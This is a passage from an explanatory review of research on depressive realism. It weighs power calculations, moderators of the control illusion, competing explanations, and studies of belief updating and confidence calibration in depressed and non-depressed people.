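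Alloy also objected that Dev and colleagues screened participants for depression in advance instead of on the day, so participants' moods might have changed by the time they did the task. This would weaken any measured relationship between symptoms and judgment. If the earlier scores correlated at 0.8 with what people would have scored on the day, a true correlation of 0.20 between symptoms and perceived control would appear as 0.16. That is a modest reduction, and it wouldn't turn a negative relationship into a positive one.

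Finally, Alloy said that depressive realism had only ever appeared under certain conditions, so the new study challenged a claim she doesn't make. She describes her own view fairly, but the replication did include the condition in which the 1979 students without depression judged wrongly, where the button had no effect and the light came on often. It is unclear whether the replication had enough people in that condition.

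### How large an effect could the replication have missed?

A study's power is its chance of finding an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers often aim for 80%. To compare two groups of equal size, with the usual 5% threshold for significance, they need roughly this many people in each:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because d is squared, detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people.

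| Effect size | Where it comes from | People needed per group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.03 | Moore and Fresco, studies with an objective standard | about 17,400 |
| 0.07 | Moore and Fresco, all studies | 3,200 |
| 0.14 | Bujold and colleagues, all contingency tasks | 800 |
| 0.22 | Bujold and colleagues, useless buttons only | about 320 |
| 0.40 | The 1979 experiments, as averaged by Bujold and colleagues | 98 |

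No experiment mentioned so far comes near 800 people per group, which weakens the positive results as much as the negative ones. With 16 people per group, as there probably were in the original experiment with the frequent light, a difference has to be at least 0.7 to count as significant. If the true effect is 0.14, or even 0.22, a study of that size can reach significance only by overestimating it several times over. The mobile-phone result is also imprecise, with an effect of about 0.42 and a 90% interval from roughly 0.04 to 0.76.

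Dev and colleagues related symptoms to judgments across each whole sample, so the relevant measure is a correlation. The online sample of 246 people had 80% power to detect a correlation of about 0.18 (d of roughly 0.37), and the student sample of 134 had 80% power to detect one of about 0.24 (d of roughly 0.49). If the effect were d = 0.40 in every condition, the online sample would have had about an 87% chance of detecting it and the student sample about 62%. The chance of both missing it would have been about one in 20. If the effect were d = 0.07, their chances of detecting it would have been about 8% and 7%, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate.

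The replication is therefore good evidence against a sizeable general effect but almost none against a tiny one. The press release in Neuroscience News calls the theory "just not true", which is stronger than these numbers support, at least for the narrow claim about control.

The calculation also makes Alloy's last objection stronger than it first seems. If Dev and colleagues divided their participants evenly between the three conditions, only about 82 online workers and 45 students were in the one where the button had no effect and the light came on often. Samples of that size can reliably detect only correlations of at least about 0.31 and 0.41, respectively. If depressive realism occurs only in that condition, with an effect of 0.40, there was a more than 40% chance that both samples would miss it. For an effect of 0.7, the smallest that the original experiment could have found significant,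 that chance was only about one in 20.

So the effect in that condition is probably smaller than the one Alloy and Abramson reported in 1979, but it could still be larger than the estimates from the meta-analyses. A better test would give at least 320 people with depressive symptoms and 320 without them a button that has no effect on a light that comes on often, and ask them to rate their control only at the end. It would also need a similar number of people in a condition where the button does affect the light.

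## When does the effect appear, and what could explain it?

An average advantage of 0.14 standard deviations could mean that dysphoric people judge their control slightly better in every situation, or much better in a few situations and no better in the rest. Experiments that vary the situation mostly support the second. They also help test explanations, because a good explanation should account for the cases where the effect disappears or reverses.

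### Frequent outcomes and long pauses

In the 1979 experiment with a useless button and no money, the groups differed only when the light came on often, which is also when people in general tend to overestimate their influence. *Illusions of causality* uses the same error to explain why so many Americans treat back pain with alternative medicine. Back pain often clears up by itself, so whatever people try seems to work. They seldom use alternative medicine for conditions that rarely improve on their own.

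Msetfi, Murphy and colleagues (2005), in *Depressive realism and outcome density bias in contingency judgments*, varied how often the outcome occurred and how long the pauses between trials were. Depressed and non-depressed people differed only when the outcome was frequent and the pauses were long. In the other conditions, according to *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning*, non-depressed people didn't overestimate their control, so depressed people had no illusion to avoid.

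The available responses may matter too. *Accounting for depressive realism in contingency judgments*, which tested groups of 46 and 60 undergraduates, found the effect only when students chose between pressing and not pressing. When not pressing is an option, waiting through a pause looks much like choosing it, which may be why the pauses make a difference.

*Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control*, mentioned earlier, used the longest pauses. Over an eight-hour day, 106 students received 40 notifications, about 12 minutes apart. After opening one, they had three seconds to press a button on the screen, and a sound then played 25% or 75% of the time whether they pressed or not. Students with few symptoms rated their control higher than the others did, but this difference didn't depend significantly on how often the sound played (p = 0.43). That result fits the finding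 about pauses better than the one about frequency, but it is weak evidence on frequency because the design split the students into eight groups of about 13.

The researchers also sent the students messages about other possible causes of the sound. They told some to think about steady influences such as the phone network, and others to think about the places they visited during the day. Only the first group gave significantly higher ratings when the sound was frequent. A short message could therefore strengthen or weaken the illusion, whatever the student's mood.

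### Observers and induced moods

In 1985 the psychologists Benassi and Mahler had students do the button task with an observer in the room. The usual pattern reversed, with the depressed students giving the higher estimates of their control. But according to the abstract, quoted in *Moderately more than you wanted to know*, the two groups did not reliably differ in front of an observer when the light came on infrequently.

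An observer doesn't change what the button does, so if depressed students had simply worked out that it was useless, they should have said so when watched as well. Their ratings may therefore depend partly on how they want to appear. Alternatively, being watched may have made them press more often, which could also raise their ratings, as explained below.

Alloy, Abramson and Viscusi (1981), in *Induced mood and the illusion of control*, tested whether a temporary mood is enough to produce the effect. They briefly changed the moods of 40 non-depressed and 40 depressed women. Non-depressed women made to feel sad accurately judged how much control a useless button gave them, while depressed women made to feel elated overestimated their control. This suggests that current mood matters more than symptoms over the previous weeks. It also lends some support to Alloy's complaint that the 2022 replication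 did not screen participants on the day of testing.

People who have just done an exercise designed to make them sad may guess what the experimenters expect of them. The procedure also changed a behavioural measure of depression, so the women's actions may have changed along with their feelings. Alloy and colleagues inferred from their results that successful treatment for depression may make patients more prone to the illusion of control.

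### Patients

If low mood improves judgment, we might expect clinically depressed people to show the effect most clearly. In *A Test of the Depressive Realism Hypothesis in Clinically Depressed Subjects*, Dobson and Pusch (1995) gave a button that had no effect to 15 depressed women, 15 who had recovered and 15 who had never been depressed. They predicted that only the depressed women would be realistic, and found "limited support" for this. With groups this small, the study could hardly have settled the question.

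In *Depressive realism and clinical depression*, patients looked more accurate than other people when judging their control over an outcome that a button didn't affect, largely because they gave lower estimates of how often the outcome had occurred. When the button did give them control, they underestimated how much they had.

In *Testing for Depressive Realism in a Clinically Depressed Sample*, Venkatesh, Moulds and Mitchell tried to create ideal conditions for the effect. They tested 28 clinically depressed people and 39 others, using 15-second pauses and a light that came on in 30 of 40 trials. Beforehand, they had half the participants ruminate (dwell on the causes and consequences of their feelings), because rumination might distract depressed people during the pauses. The rest thought about neutral things, such as the layout of a classroom.

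Every group overestimated its control, and neither depression nor rumination made a significant difference. The depressed participants' ratings were somewhat lower, but the confidence interval ran from 0.19 standard deviations against realism to 0.80 in favour of it, so the result is compatible with either no effect or a large one. It shows that clinically depressed people can have the illusion of control. This fits Moore and Fresco's finding, reported by Venkatesh and colleagues, that both groups overestimate their control by similar amounts (0.53 and 0.60 standard deviations).

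### Personal values and explanatory habits

*The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning* tested whether the link between control and mood depends on how much people value control. Its three online experiments had 127, 324 and 272 participants from European universities. Participants rated their agreement with individualist values, such as self-reliance, and collectivist values, such as shared aims, and then tried to produce a ping by pressing the space bar.

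The link between low perceived control and depression varied with people's collectivist values. People who perceived more control tended to have more symptoms of mania, and individualist values statistically accounted for that link. Low perceived control may therefore not mean the same thing for everyone's mental health. These findings are correlations among volunteers, and in the first experiment only 127 of the 257 people who started the survey finished it.

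Other research concerns attributional style, people's habitual way of explaining good and bad events. *Depressive Realism and Attributional Style* (Fresco, Moore and colleagues, 2016) compared 105 mostly white students from the American Midwest with 105 mostly African American students from the South. In both samples, students at risk of depression were biased towards pessimism. The results for students who were already dysphoric differed between the samples, so they offer no consistent support for realism.

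### A missing self-serving bias

Alloy and Abramson's explanation, that non-depressed people protect their self-esteem more than depressed people do, fits the experiments with money. The effect of an observer also suggests that self-image matters, but the explanation doesn't clearly predict the direction of the effect. An audience might make depressed people want to look competent, or it might make them more afraid of boasting. Only the first possibility fits, and it is easy to choose it after seeing the results.

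The effect of the pauses is harder to explain by a motive to protect self-esteem, because waiting longer between trials doesn't make a green light more flattering. That motive probably contributes when people care about the outcome, but something else seems to be involved when they don't.

### Counting the pauses

Msetfi and colleagues proposed that non-depressed people treat the pauses as evidence. During a pause nobody presses the button and the light stays off. Someone who counts this as another case of "no press, no light" will conclude that the light seldom comes on without a press.

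Suppose a participant presses on 20 of 40 trials and counts each of the 40 pauses as an extra trial with no press and no light. If the light comes on 75% of the time whether or not the participant presses, it comes on in 15 of the 20 trials without a press. Adding the pauses makes that 15 out of 60, or 25%, so the apparent contingency is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. The table shows the same calculation for other conditions.

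| Light on after pressing / not pressing | ΔP from trials alone | ΔP with pauses counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 75% / 75% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 25% / 25% | 0 | 0.17 |
| 75% / 50% | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 75% / 0% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

This explains why the illusion appears only when the light comes on often, since counting the pauses adds much less when the light is rare. If a longer pause counts as more than one event, it also explains why the illusion grows with the length of the pause. On this account, depressed people make less use of information from the background, which brings their answers closer to the experimenter's ΔP. Msetfi and colleagues therefore regard the effect as a sign of impaired processing.

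*Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* goes further and argues that the non-depressed participants were correct. That depends on whether the pauses are fair evidence. In these experiments the light could not come on during a pause, so the pauses are not evidence of what pressing does during a trial. The non-depressed participants' mistake is understandable, since it is reasonable to consider the hours when nobody touched a heater when checking whether it works. But it is still a mistake if the question is about the button.

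The account also conflicts with the 1979 results. Non-depressed students judged their control accurately in the 75%/50% condition, even though trials were about 14 seconds apart and counting those pauses should have made them greatly overestimate it. In the mobile-phone study, students with few symptoms rated their control at only 14.9 on a scale that ran to 100, when counting the 12-minute pauses should have produced a very strong illusion. Perhaps people stop counting a pause once it is long enough to feel like a separate part of the day.

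Rumination could explain why depressed people overlook the pauses. Venkatesh and colleagues tried to induce it, and this didn't lower anyone's ratings, but they did so before the task and didn't check whether participants were still ruminating during the pauses.

### Pressing less often

Blanco, Matute and Vadillo suggested in *Depressive Realism: Wiser or Quieter?* (2009) that depressed people simply press the button less often. Suppose again that the light comes on in 75% of 40 trials whatever anyone does, and compare two people.

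| Number of presses | Pressed: light on / off | Not pressed: light on / off | ΔP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 36 | 27 / 9 | 3 / 1 | 0.75 − 0.75 = 0 |
| 20 | 15 / 5 | 15 / 5 | 0.75 − 0.75 = 0 |

The button doesn't affect the light for either person, but the first sees a press and a light together 27 times, and the second only 15 times. People tend to give such coincidences too much weight, so the first person is likely to feel more in control.

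The first person also has only four trials that show what happens without a press. Blanco and colleagues compare this to an athlete who performs a lucky ritual before every competition and wins 80% of the time. Unless the athlete sometimes skips the ritual, they can't discover that the results would be just as good without it. Pressing about half the time is the best way to find out whether a button works, but a poor way to get the light if it does.

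In a test of this idea, 66 internet volunteers tried to make a blue flash reappear by pressing the space bar. The 25 dysphoric volunteers pressed on fewer trials and rated their control lower than the others did. Across the whole group, people who pressed more tended to rate their control higher, with a correlation of 0.32.

The same researchers repeated the experiment with 49 students in *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect*. This time they used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the relation between two variables runs through a third. On a standardised scale, the relation between symptoms and ratings was −0.27, which narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Students with more symptoms pressed less (−0.52), and students who pressed more gave higher ratings even when symptoms were held constant (0.40). The part that runs through pressing is therefore

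−0.52 × 0.40 = −0.21

That leaves only −0.06 for any direct effect of symptoms.

In a second study, researchers told 103 internet volunteers to press often and another 95 to press on half the trials. If mood affects ratings by changing how much people press, telling them how often to press should remove that effect. As predicted, symptoms were no longer related to pressing, nor did they predict ratings (0.01). How much people pressed still predicted their ratings (0.33).

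This is good evidence that pressing matters, but it doesn't prove that pressing causes the illusion. Volunteers told to press often pressed on 65% of trials and gave an average rating of 30.5, compared with 48% and 26.1 in the other group. The difference in ratings could easily be due to chance. Most of the evidence is therefore the correlation between individuals' pressing and their ratings, and the causation could run the other way, since people who think a button works have a reason to keep pressing it. The study also had no group that pressed freely, so the claim that instructions removed the effect of mood relies on a comparison with earlier experiments.

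Passivity can't be the whole explanation. Alloy and Abramson's students were told to try both pressing and not pressing, and they did. In Venkatesh and colleagues' study, depressed people pressed on about 52% of trials and the others on about 57%, a difference that was not significant. When the researchers left out 19 people who had pressed unusually often or rarely, the two groups' average ratings were almost identical, at about 35. That fits the passivity account, but it could also be due to chance in a sample this small.

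### A higher threshold for claiming control

Allan, Siegel and Hannah proposed another explanation in *The sad truth about depressive realism*. They drew on psychophysics, which studies how people detect things like faint sounds. Whether someone reports hearing a sound depends on how well they hear and how sure they want to be before saying yes. Similarly, depressed people may judge contingency no better than others but need stronger evidence before they say they have control.

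Signal detection theory separates the two. Suppose each session gives a person an impression of control that varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 1. The impression averages 0 for useless buttons and 1 for working ones. The person says "I have control" whenever the impression exceeds a threshold. The table uses these invented numbers and assumes that half the buttons work.

| Threshold | Claims control over a useless button | Claims control over a working button | Correct overall |
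| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 31% | 69% | 69% |
| 1.0 | 16% | 50% | 67% |

A person with the higher threshold makes about half as many false claims about useless buttons, but also misses more of the working ones. The ability to tell the two kinds of button apart is called sensitivity, or d′:

d′ = z(correct claims) − z(false claims)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance on the normal curve. The result is 1 for both thresholds, so neither person discriminates better, although the more reluctant one seems more accurate when none of the buttons has any effect.

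Much like the reluctant person in this example, the patients in *Depressive realism and clinical depression* made fewer false claims of control but also recognized too little of the control they had. Tang also found that mildly depressed students' judgments of control became more accurate over several tasks, yet depressed women perceived the stimuli less accurately than non-depressed women did. The main evidence against a uniformly higher threshold is the 1979 experiment in which students lost money. The dysphoric students claimed more control than the others, so mood would have to affect the threshold differently when people are losing.

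One experiment seems to show that dysphoric people discriminate better between more and less effective actions. In 2012, Msetfi and colleagues gave 48 students two buttons and asked them to produce as many flashes as possible. One button produced a flash on 85% of presses and the other on 15%, and these rates swapped after 25 seconds. Dysphoric students made 50.1% of their presses on the button that was better in the second half, compared with 47.6% for non-dysphoric students (p = 0.041). The researchers interpreted this as greater sensitivity, because someone who followed the switch closely would press each button about half the time.

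But so would someone who pressed at random. Comparing the two halves is more informative. The non-dysphoric students made 13.3% of their presses on that button in the first half and 82.0% in the second, a rise of about 69 points. The dysphoric students went from 17.4% to 82.7%, a rise of about 65 points, so by that measure they were no better at telling which button worked. They did recover faster on trials where the flash was hidden, so the study offers a little support for better discrimination.

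### Which explanations apply to forecasting?

Passivity can't make anyone better at forecasting an election or an epidemic, because the forecaster isn't pressing a button to try to produce the outcome. Coincidences can also mislead people who only observe. *Illusions of causality* reports that people overrate a useless drug more when many of the patients they read about have taken it. But the reader's mood doesn't change how many patients took the drug. A passive forecaster might even do worse by looking up less information.

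Lacking a self-serving bias would help mainly on questions where the forecaster has a personal stake, such as whether her own project will succeed.

If depressed people make less use of uneventful periods, their forecasts could be less accurate. For example, if a country has had two coups in 40 years, a forecaster who remembers the coups but gives too little weight to the 38 quiet years will overestimate the risk of another. This is speculative, since ignoring a pause between flashes of light is very different from ignoring decades of history.

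A higher threshold could carry over to forecasting most easily, because a person who is slow to say "I have control" may be equally slow to say "this will go well". Suppose two ceasefires have a 30% and a 60% chance of holding. An optimist says 40% and 70%, and a gloomier colleague who subtracts ten points from each forecast gets both right. If the optimist had already said 30% and 60%, subtracting ten points would have made the forecasts worse. In both cases, the forecasts stay 30 points apart, so the gloomier forecaster is no better at telling which ceasefire is more likely to hold.

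## Are depressed people more realistic about themselves and their own future?

People often predict events in their own lives, such as whether they will pass an exam, catch a cold or quarrel with their partner next month. These forecasts are closer to everyday judgment than ratings of how much control a button gives, and researchers can check many of them by waiting to see what happens. Depressed people clearly expect less from their future than other people do, but it is harder to establish whether other people expect too much and whether depressed people expect too little.

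### Predictions checked against events

In *Depression, Realism, and the Overconfidence Effect*, David Dunning and Amber Story (1991) asked students to predict events in their academic and social lives and to say how likely each prediction was to be right. Both dysphoric and non-dysphoric students were overconfident, but the dysphoric students were more so because their predictions came true less often.

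One reason was that dysphoric students more often predicted that events with a low base rate would happen. Suppose that each event on a list happens to 20% of students, and that two students have no idea which ones will happen to them. If one predicts "yes" for a random 20% of the list and the other for a random 40%, the first will be right 68% of the time and the second 56%. If both are 75% confident in their predictions, the first is overconfident by 7 points and the second by 19.

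Dysphoric students were also less often right when they made optimistic predictions (that something good would happen or that something bad would not). In those cases they were, if anything, too hopeful about their own lives.

Yes/no predictions are a crude way to measure pessimism because they don't distinguish a 10% chance from a 40% one. Strunk, Lopez and DeRubeis therefore asked for probabilities in *Depressive symptoms are associated with unrealistic negative predictions of future life events* (2006). They recruited 153 people through internet announcements, asked them to estimate the chance of 40 events over the next 30 days, and then asked which events had occurred. People with many depressive symptoms were significantly pessimistic. Those with few symptoms were somewhat optimistic, but not significantly so, and those with mild symptoms had no systematic bias.

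If bias shifts steadily from optimism to pessimism as symptoms increase, it has to pass through zero somewhere. Here it did so among people with mild symptoms, but that alone doesn't make them "sadder but wiser". An average bias of zero doesn't make individual predictions accurate, and people with more symptoms made less precise predictions about undesirable events. *Moderators of the Relationship between Cognitive Bias and Depressive Symptoms* (2007), a thesis at Ohio State University, also found this relation between symptoms and bias.

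Strunk later worked with Joseph Maffly-Kipp and others on the larger study of life events mentioned earlier. They recruited 372 adults with either very high or very low symptoms of depression, according to PsyPost, and surveyed them three times, a month apart. Each time, participants estimated how likely each of 20 good and 20 bad events was in the coming month and reported which had happened in the previous month. The highly depressed group's pessimism was about good events, such as a leisure trip. Their predictions about bad events, such as a headache, were less accurate than the other group's, counting errors in both directions.

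Participants reported the outcomes themselves, so memory could distort the comparison. If depressed people tend to forget good events, their reports make their predictions look less pessimistic than they were. Pessimism can also be self-fulfilling, since someone who expects a dull month may turn down invitations that would have made it less dull. Depressed people's expectations were too low despite both possibilities. The study can't show whether people with mild symptoms are unbiased, because the researchers didn't recruit any.

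### Learning from good and bad news

The neuroscientist Tali Sharot and her colleagues proposed that healthy people remain too optimistic about their lives, despite experience, because they take in good news more readily than bad. They tested the idea with a belief-updating task. A participant estimates her chance of, say, being burgled, sees the average rate for people in similar circumstances, and later estimates her own chance again.

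For an unpleasant event, the news is good if the average is lower than her first estimate and bad if it is higher. The researchers score the change so that moving towards the average always counts as positive:

Update after good news = first estimate − second estimate

Update after bad news = second estimate − first estimate

Someone who estimates their risk of a bad event at 40%, learns that the average is 30% and revises their estimate to 32% has updated by 8 percentage points. Someone who starts at 20% and revises to 23% after seeing the same average has updated by only 3. If healthy people consistently respond like this, their expectations will drift towards optimism even when the news is balanced.

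Korn and colleagues (2014) found this asymmetry in healthy people but not in hospital patients with depression. Garrett, Sharot and colleagues (2014), in *Losing the rose tinted glasses*, then gave the task to 15 depressed people who were not taking medication and 14 healthy people while scanning their brains. Thirteen of the 14 healthy people updated more after good news than after bad news, compared with nine of the 15 depressed people. The groups responded similarly to good news, but the depressed people revised their estimates more after bad news. Activity in one region of their right parietal lobe also tracked the size of bad-news errors more closely than it did in the healthy people.

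The researchers described the depressed group's updating as unbiased. But the group had only 15 people, so the lack of a significant difference between updating after good news and after bad news is weak evidence that no difference existed. A majority still updated more after good news. Most of the group were only mildly or moderately depressed, and the researchers warned that people with severe depression might have a negative bias.

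### Can a rational person look optimistic?

A more basic problem with the task is that it can count good news as bad. Suppose a woman with no family history of a certain disease correctly believes that her risk is half the average. She thinks the average is 40%, so she estimates her own risk at 20%. The screen then shows that the average is 30%, and she sensibly lowers her estimate to 15%. But the experimenter records the trial as bad news, because 30% is higher than her first estimate of 20%, and gives her an update of −5. Her correct reasoning therefore looks like a refusal to accept bad news.

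A man who correctly thinks his risk is twice the average could have the opposite problem. If he believes the average is 20%, he will estimate his own risk at 40%. When he learns that the average is 30%, he should raise his estimate to 60%, but the experimenter will record this as a failure to learn from good news, because 30% is lower than his first estimate. The two kinds of error would cancel if both cases were equally common. They probably aren't, because a few people at high risk can raise the average enough that most people are right to put their own risk below it.

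For uncommon *good* events, the same reasoning makes rational people look pessimistic. In *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016) argued from simulations that the task can't properly test for bias, and they found no evidence of bias in five experiments. Their simulated participants were rational and had no optimism, yet showed the usual pattern for bad events (Medical Xpress, 2016). Real participants learned less from good news when the events were good, such as living past 90.

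*Optimistic update bias holds firm*, a reply by defenders of the bias, reanalysed those experiments and reported that, after correcting for confounds, people did show an optimistic bias for good events. Critics had also objected that some of the good events, such as going to a favourite restaurant, were too likely, and that the experimenters had made up the probabilities. Participants may have realised the probabilities were made up and ignored them.

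Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, next tested neutral events, which nobody has a reason to hope for or fear, such as whether the next passing car would be black (Medical Xpress, 2021). They found the same apparent bias, which optimism can't explain. Their results also varied between samples and methods of analysis in ways that nobody could interpret. Garrett and Sharot (2023) tried to replicate the result but found no bias for neutral events.

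The simulations show that healthy people's asymmetry could be an artefact, but don't prove that it is. They also provide another possible explanation for the difference between depressed and healthy people. Depressed people may more often believe that their risks are above average, as the man in the example does, and this would lower their scores for learning from good news. This objection applies less to Garrett and colleagues' results because the two groups' first estimates did not differ significantly, although a difference could easily be missed in such small groups.

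### A larger test

The studies by Korn, Garrett and their colleagues came from one research group. Hobbs, Vozarova and colleagues (2022), in *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?*, carried out the first independent replication, with 54 people who had severe symptoms and 56 who had few or none. They expected about 93% of the first group to meet the criteria for a diagnosis, but did not conduct diagnostic interviews. They used 40 bad events, as in the earlier work, and added 40 good ones.

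The finding replicated for bad events. Healthy people moved 12.5 points towards the average after good news and 8.0 after bad news, while depressed people moved 10.5 and 11.3 points. The difference in pattern narrowly met the researchers' strict threshold for significance (p = 0.004, with a threshold of 0.005). For good events, healthy people moved exactly as far after good news as after bad.

Someone who updates equally on good and bad news may seem accurate but still make inaccurate estimates. To check accuracy, we combined the averages that Hobbs and colleagues reported for the good-news and bad-news trials. The last two columns of the table show how many percentage points each group's estimates were above the population rate.

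| Events | Group | First estimate | Above the rate at first | Above the rate after seeing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad | Healthy | 36% | 4 | 0 |
| Bad | Depressed | 45% | 14 | 10 |
| Good | Healthy | 41% | 16 | 14 |
| Good | Depressed | 33% | 9 | 7 |

The healthy group responded unevenly to good and bad news when updating its estimates of bad events, but ended up with almost no average bias. The depressed group weighed both kinds of news equally and still overestimated the likelihood of bad events by ten points, because its initial estimates were much too high and the updates didn't correct them enough.

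The depressed group's estimates for good events were closer to the population rates. But both groups overestimated the chances of both good and bad events, so optimism doesn't explain part of the error. People often overestimate the chances of fairly uncommon events, and the average rates here were about 32% for bad events and 25% for good ones. When people overestimate in general, someone who gives lower numbers for good events will be more accurate about them, and someone who gives higher numbers for bad events will be less accurate. Across all 80 events, the two groups' first estimates were about equally accurate, differing from the population rates in either direction by an average of about 24 points for healthy people and 25 for depressed people.

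However, a person's true risk can differ from the population rate. The depressed participants were younger, and fewer of them had jobs or owned homes, so some of their higher estimates may have been justified. More than half of each group also doubted that the rates on the screen were accurate.

Whether depressed people updated their estimates evenly depends on the measure. Their overestimates of bad events were larger than their underestimates, so moving the same number of points in each case corrected a smaller share of the overestimates. Hobbs and colleagues divided each update by the size of the error and found that the depressed group corrected 38% of the error after good news and 54% after bad news, a bias towards pessimism. For good events, both groups were biased towards optimism. The researchers acknowledged that these inconsistent results might reflect a problem with the task.

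### Gloomy expectations or biased learning?

People can end up pessimistic because they start with low expectations, give too much weight to bad news, or both. Gagne, Agai and colleagues (2022), in *Biased belief priors versus biased belief updating*, separated these possibilities in a study of about 65 Berkeley undergraduates. The students wrote profiles for an imaginary technology internship and chose between pairs of other students' profiles. Each then estimated the chance that their own profile was in the more popular half. They revised this estimate 20 times, each time after being told whether someone had chosen them over another student. Ten of these results were favourable and ten unfavourable.

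This design avoids several problems with the life-events task. The feedback was about the student personally, everyone received the same mix of good and bad news, and the researchers knew how popular each profile really was. They described the students' learning with this equation:

new belief = old belief + η × (b × feedback − old belief)

Feedback is 1 if someone chose the student and 0 if not. The learning rate η, which averaged about 0.1, sets how far beliefs move each time. The bias b is 1 for a student who treats good and bad news equally. If that student's belief starts at 50%, a success raises it to 55% and a rejection lowers it to 45%. If b is 0.7, a rejection still lowers the belief to 45%, but a success raises it only to 52%.

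Students with more symptoms specific to depression started with lower expectations (r = −0.33), but their updating was not significantly more negative (r = −0.13). Students with more symptoms specific to anxiety started with ordinary expectations but gave more weight to bad news (r = −0.32). The depressed people in Hobbs and colleagues' study were also very anxious, averaging 13.4 on an anxiety questionnaire that runs from 0 to 21, compared with 1.8 for the healthy group, so their greater response to bad news may have come from anxiety. A study with 65 students is too small to confirm this, and few of them were likely to be as ill as Hobbs and colleagues' depressed participants.

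*Depression, Generalized Anxiety Disorder, and Certainty in Pessimistic Predictions about the Future* (2007) reports that, in a sample of 65 undergraduates, both anxious and depressed students tended to expect bad events, but only depression was associated with predicting that good events would not happen. This fits the pessimism about good events in Maffly-Kipp's study, although the 2007 study measured only expectations.

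Gagne and colleagues also tested depressive realism directly. Depression was unrelated to how accurately students predicted their own popularity (r = −0.02). Other students chose the profiles of more depressed students slightly less often, but this difference was not significant and did not explain the more depressed students' lower expectations.

Hardly any of the students could predict their own popularity. The correlation between their expectations and their actual popularity was only 0.06. On average, they put their chance of being in the top half at 49.8%, which is almost exactly right for the group, so there was no general optimism for depression to remove. If anything, the students were modest, since they gave an unknown student of similar popularity a 55% chance. This is like a forecaster who always gives the base rate and can't tell one question from another. Lower expectations in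 such a group make the predictions more pessimistic without making them more insightful.

Good news may also affect depressed people only briefly. In Maffly-Kipp's study, people with high levels of depressive symptoms readily raised their expectations after a good event, but had often lowered them again by the third survey. Their revised expectations about bad events were more stable. Kube and colleagues found a similar pattern in a laboratory task, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Depression May Cause Us to View Success as an Exception*. Depressed people accepted positive feedback about the task but were less likely to take it as a sign that they would succeed at other things. This may be why a depressed person can do well at work for years without becoming more hopeful about the next job.

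### Confidence in one's own answers

Personal forecasts are hard to score because people's lives differ. Stone, Dodrill and Johnson (2001) instead used general-knowledge questions to test whether depressed people are realistic or merely negative. In such studies, people answer a question and state how likely their answer is to be right.

*Postdecision Evidence Integration and Depressive Symptoms* (Moses-Payne, Rollwage and colleagues, 2019) reviews such studies and reports mixed results. When people rate each answer as they go, depressed people tend to be less overconfident than others, which supports depressive realism. In some studies, however, their confidence was lower only for correct answers, where lower confidence isn't an advantage. When people rate their performance after the whole test, depressed people are about twice as likely as others to say they did worse than chance. On a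 true/false test, that means thinking they would have done better by tossing a coin. A negative memory of the test may explain these later ratings.

Whether lower confidence looks like realism depends heavily on how hard the questions are. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In the invented example below, two people know the same amount, but one is always ten points less confident.

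| Questions | Correct answers | Typical person's confidence | Gloomier person's confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard | 60% | 75% (15 too high) | 65% (5 too high) |
| Easy | 90% | 85% (5 too low) | 75% (15 too low) |

A researcher who asked only hard questions would conclude that the gloomier person was more realistic, while one who asked only easy questions would conclude that the same person had a distorted view of their own knowledge. If half the questions were hard and half were easy, the two people would have the same calibration error. Lower confidence improves calibration only if confidence was too high to begin with and the reduction isn't too large. This may be one reason for the mixed results, and it makes studies of confidence hard to interpret unless one knows how well calibrated the non-depressed group was. In the 2022 replication by Dev and colleagues, symptoms were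 unrelated to overconfidence about an intelligence test.

Newer studies control the difficulty. Moses-Payne and colleagues had 416 online workers judge which of two squares contained more flickering dots. A computer adjusted the difference for each person until they were right about 71% of the time, so that less confident people couldn't simply be worse at the task. The workers then stated how likely each answer was to be correct, and earned points for accuracy:

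points = 100 × [1 − (correct − confidence)²]

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, so this is the Brier score reversed so that higher is better. Someone who is right 71% of the time and always says 71% averages 79.4 points per answer. If they always said 81%, or always said 61%, they would average 78.4, so overconfidence and underconfidence of the same size lower the score equally.

People with more depressive symptoms were slightly less confident, but the relation narrowly missed significance (β = −0.099, p = 0.056). Self-esteem predicted confidence about twice as strongly (β = 0.203), even after the researchers controlled for depressive symptoms. Perhaps low self-esteem makes people less confident even in a task about dots, whether or not they are depressed.

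The researchers also measured metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well people's confidence distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones. It is separate from average confidence, much as resolution is separate from bias in forecasting, and it was not related to depressive symptoms. Rouault and colleagues had earlier found, in two samples of almost 500 people each, that those with more symptoms of anxiety and depression were less confident. They also found weak evidence that these people were better at recognising their mistakes, but the result was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, and Moses-Payne and colleagues did not confirm it.

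People with more symptoms changed their confidence more when they saw extra dots after answering (β = 0.119, p = 0.045). The extra dots always favoured the correct square, so a larger change was usually an improvement. Without misleading dots, the experiment can't show whether these people were better at using evidence or just more easily swayed.

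## Do depressed people forecast public events more accurately?

Public events such as football results and company profits are a cleaner test of forecasting accuracy than events in forecasters' own lives, because everyone can forecast the same event, the forecasters can't bring it about, and checking the outcome doesn't rely on anyone's memory. Two research teams have looked for a link between depression and accuracy about such events, with opposite results. One found that more depressed people made worse forecasts of a football World Cup. The other found that people forecast company profits slightly better when more Americans reported a diagnosis of depression.

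### The 2010 World Cup

Jain, Bearden and Filipowicz (2013), in *Depression and forecast accuracy*, collected probability forecasts before and during the 2010 World Cup. According to RealClearMarkets' *Why We're Lousy Predictors Of the Future* (2011), which describes an earlier version of the study, they recruited 1,110 football fans, screened them for depression and offered cash prizes for good forecasts. Screening detects symptoms but doesn't establish a diagnosis, so many of the fans classed as depressed were probably dysphoric rather than clinically depressed.

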